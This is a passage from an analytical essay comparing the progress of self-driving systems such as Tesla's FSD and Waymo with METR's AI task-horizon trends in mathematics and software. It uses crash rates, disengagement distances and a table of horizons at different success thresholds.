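Waymo's recent record is consistent with this. It had 34 airbag crashes in its first 96 million miles, up to June 2025, and about 44 in the next 175 million, as inferred from its newer figures. The rate fell from about 0.35 to 0.25 crashes per million miles, a factor of 1.4 in a year, though much of that drop could be due to chance. If other drivers caused most of these crashes, even a large improvement in Waymo's driving would barely lower the rate.

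Conversely, a car can fail without crashing. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall safety statistics can give too little weight to traffic jams, minor incidents and unusual situations. A robotaxi that stops in the middle of a junction and waits for help has not completed its trip, but it does not raise the crash rate.

### The standard a driving system has to meet

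The obvious standard for a self-driving car is a human driver. In the IIHS study, people had one reportable crash per 246,000 miles, so they completed about 99.993% of 17-mile drives without a reportable crash. At 99.99% reliability, Tesla's version 14 has a horizon of about 18 seconds.

The system may not be less safe by the same margin, because not every critical disengagement would have led to a crash. At 1,950 miles per critical disengagement, an unsupervised Tesla would have reportable crashes as often as human drivers do if one in 126 of those situations led to one. If one in ten did, it would crash about 13 times as often. The tracker's data cannot show which ratio is closer to the truth.

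In October 2024, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, set a more modest target when he wrote that FSD would "soon" exceed 10,000 miles between critical interventions, about a year of driving for most people (Fortune, 2024). Twenty months later, the tracker showed a fifth of that distance. Even at 10,000 miles, the 99% horizon would be two and a half hours.

Because the standards for driving are strict, a car's time horizon must double many more times before anyone can ride in it unsupervised. This makes progress look slow to the public, but it cannot explain METR's 20-month doubling time, which is measured at a 50% success rate.

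### Plentiful miles and rare events

A general shortage of data probably isn't the cause. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Hits 13 Billion Miles as User Base Reaches 1.5 Million* (2026) gives Tesla's total as 13 billion supervised miles, including 5 billion in cities. At the driving speeds METR uses, that is about 34,000 years of driving.

The system learns little from most of those miles, because nothing unusual happens in them. Suppose there are a million kinds of difficult situation, and the second most common is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. The thousand most common kinds then make up roughly half of all difficult situations, so a system that learns to handle them halves its failures. To halve them again, it has to handle about 30,000 kinds, and to halve them a third time, nearly 200,000. Each doubling of the horizon would therefore require much more learning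 than the one before, from increasingly rare situations.

Under this model, progress should slow over time. Tesla's sped up in 2025, when the distance between critical disengagements more than doubled in about seven months. A better learning method can outweigh the increasing rarity of the situations left to learn, for instance if skill in one kind of situation carries over to others. Rare events probably make driving harder, but the jump with version 14 shows that they don't by themselves determine how fast it improves.

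### Measurable failures, slow feedback

Driving systems are difficult to improve because failures become rare as the system gets better, and a real drive cannot be repeated with the same traffic. A computer can still detect a takeover or a collision at least as easily as a wrong answer in mathematics.

A developer needs about 800 failures from each version to tell reliably whether a new one fails 10% less often than the old one. At one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, that takes 1.6 million miles per version, which Tesla's 1.5 million users can cover by driving about a mile each. At Waymo's crash rate, it would take 625 million miles per version, more than twice the distance Waymo has ever driven without a human driver. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic.

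Simulators can supply more attempts, but simulated pedestrians have to react as real ones would, whereas a mathematics problem requires no model of other people. Driving is therefore another case in which a clear way to check success is not enough to produce fast progress. Tesla has far more feedback than Waymo but a weaker system, so the amount of feedback cannot be the main reason their systems differ in quality.

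### Seeing, reacting and recovering

Driving systems have perception built specifically for driving. Waymo combines cameras with other sensors and detailed maps of each city, while Tesla's system is meant to work on any road. Some critics say that comparing these systems with ordinary cars, many of them old, mainly shows the benefit of expensive sensors and automatic emergency braking. But according to Roth, the two main causes of disengagements on version 14 of Tesla's system are wrong lane choices and navigation or map errors. Both can happen even when the car perceives its surroundings correctly.

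A driving system has to respond within a fraction of a second because the car keeps moving while the system computes. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers 88 feet per second. If the system needed 23 seconds for each decision, roughly as long as GPT-6 Astra seems to take for a turn on OSWorld 2.0, the car would travel almost 0.4 miles between decisions. The system also has to run on a computer that fits in the car and works without a reliable internet connection.

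Language models have improved partly because developers let them do more computation per task, which helped GPT-6 Astra greatly in the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3. A carmaker cannot do the same, and it has to make each new version run on computers it installed in cars years earlier. But the largest improvement in the tracker's history came between versions 13.2.9 and 14.2, which both ran on Tesla's fourth-generation hardware (HW4), so on-board computing probably had not been holding Tesla back until then.

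A car can correct many small mistakes by steering back into its lane or slowing down in uncertain situations, but it can't undo a collision. This mainly raises the reliability that people demand. It affects METR's horizon less, because a disengagement counts as a failure whether or not the mistake was reversible.

### A separate technology

Driving systems are separate from the general language models that write software and solve mathematics problems, so better training on text does not automatically improve them. A carmaker has to find its own way to turn more computation into better driving. This may be the simplest explanation for the different growth rates, since two technologies from different companies need not advance together.

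Tesla's history gives this some support. For years its engineers wrote many of the car's driving rules by hand. Tesla replaced them with a neural network trained to turn camera images into driving actions, first in cities and only at the end of September 2024 on highways, as Fortune reported in January 2025. METR's trend therefore mixes two methods. The average distance between critical disengagements barely changed at first, from 208 miles in version 11.4.4 to 209 in version 12.6.4. The large gain came with version 14, which fits the idea that the new method needed time to mature, but Tesla changed many things at once, and one successful version is not much evidence.

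### Is driving one or two orders of magnitude below mathematics?

The claim that AI task horizons are far longer in mathematics than in driving is wrong for 2025 at 50% success. METR estimated a horizon of 50 to 200 minutes or more for contest mathematics. Version 13.2 of Tesla's system had a horizon of about 75 minutes if any takeover counts as a failure, or 7.7 hours if only critical ones do. Mathematics has no usable horizon for 2026, so the comparison for that year has to use software instead, which had a horizon of about 16 hours in May.

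| What counts as success | Tesla's horizon, first half of 2026 | Compared with 16 hours in software |
|---|---|---|
| No critical takeover, 50% of the time | 34 hours | twice as long |
| No takeover of any kind, 50% of the time | 42 minutes to 1.7 hours | 9 to 23 times shorter |
| No critical takeover, 99.99% of the time | 18 seconds | about 3,200 times shorter |

Driving is therefore about one order of magnitude behind software if every takeover counts as a failure, and it is probably further behind mathematics. If only dangerous mistakes count, Tesla's system is ahead. Driving can seem hopelessly far behind because of comparisons like the one in the last row, where a horizon at 99.99% is compared with one at 50%. Waymo can't be included in the table because its cars have no driver to take over.

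Even 34 hours may overstate the task horizon for driving, because a long drive resembles a series of separate short tasks, which METR would not count as one long task. The car has to keep track of its destination, but how it handled a junction in the morning rarely matters in the afternoon. In a 34-hour software project, by contrast, an early design mistake can ruin work done days later. The driving figure mostly measures how reliably the system repeats short manoeuvres, and is weak evidence of whether it could carry out a plan that takes a person several days.
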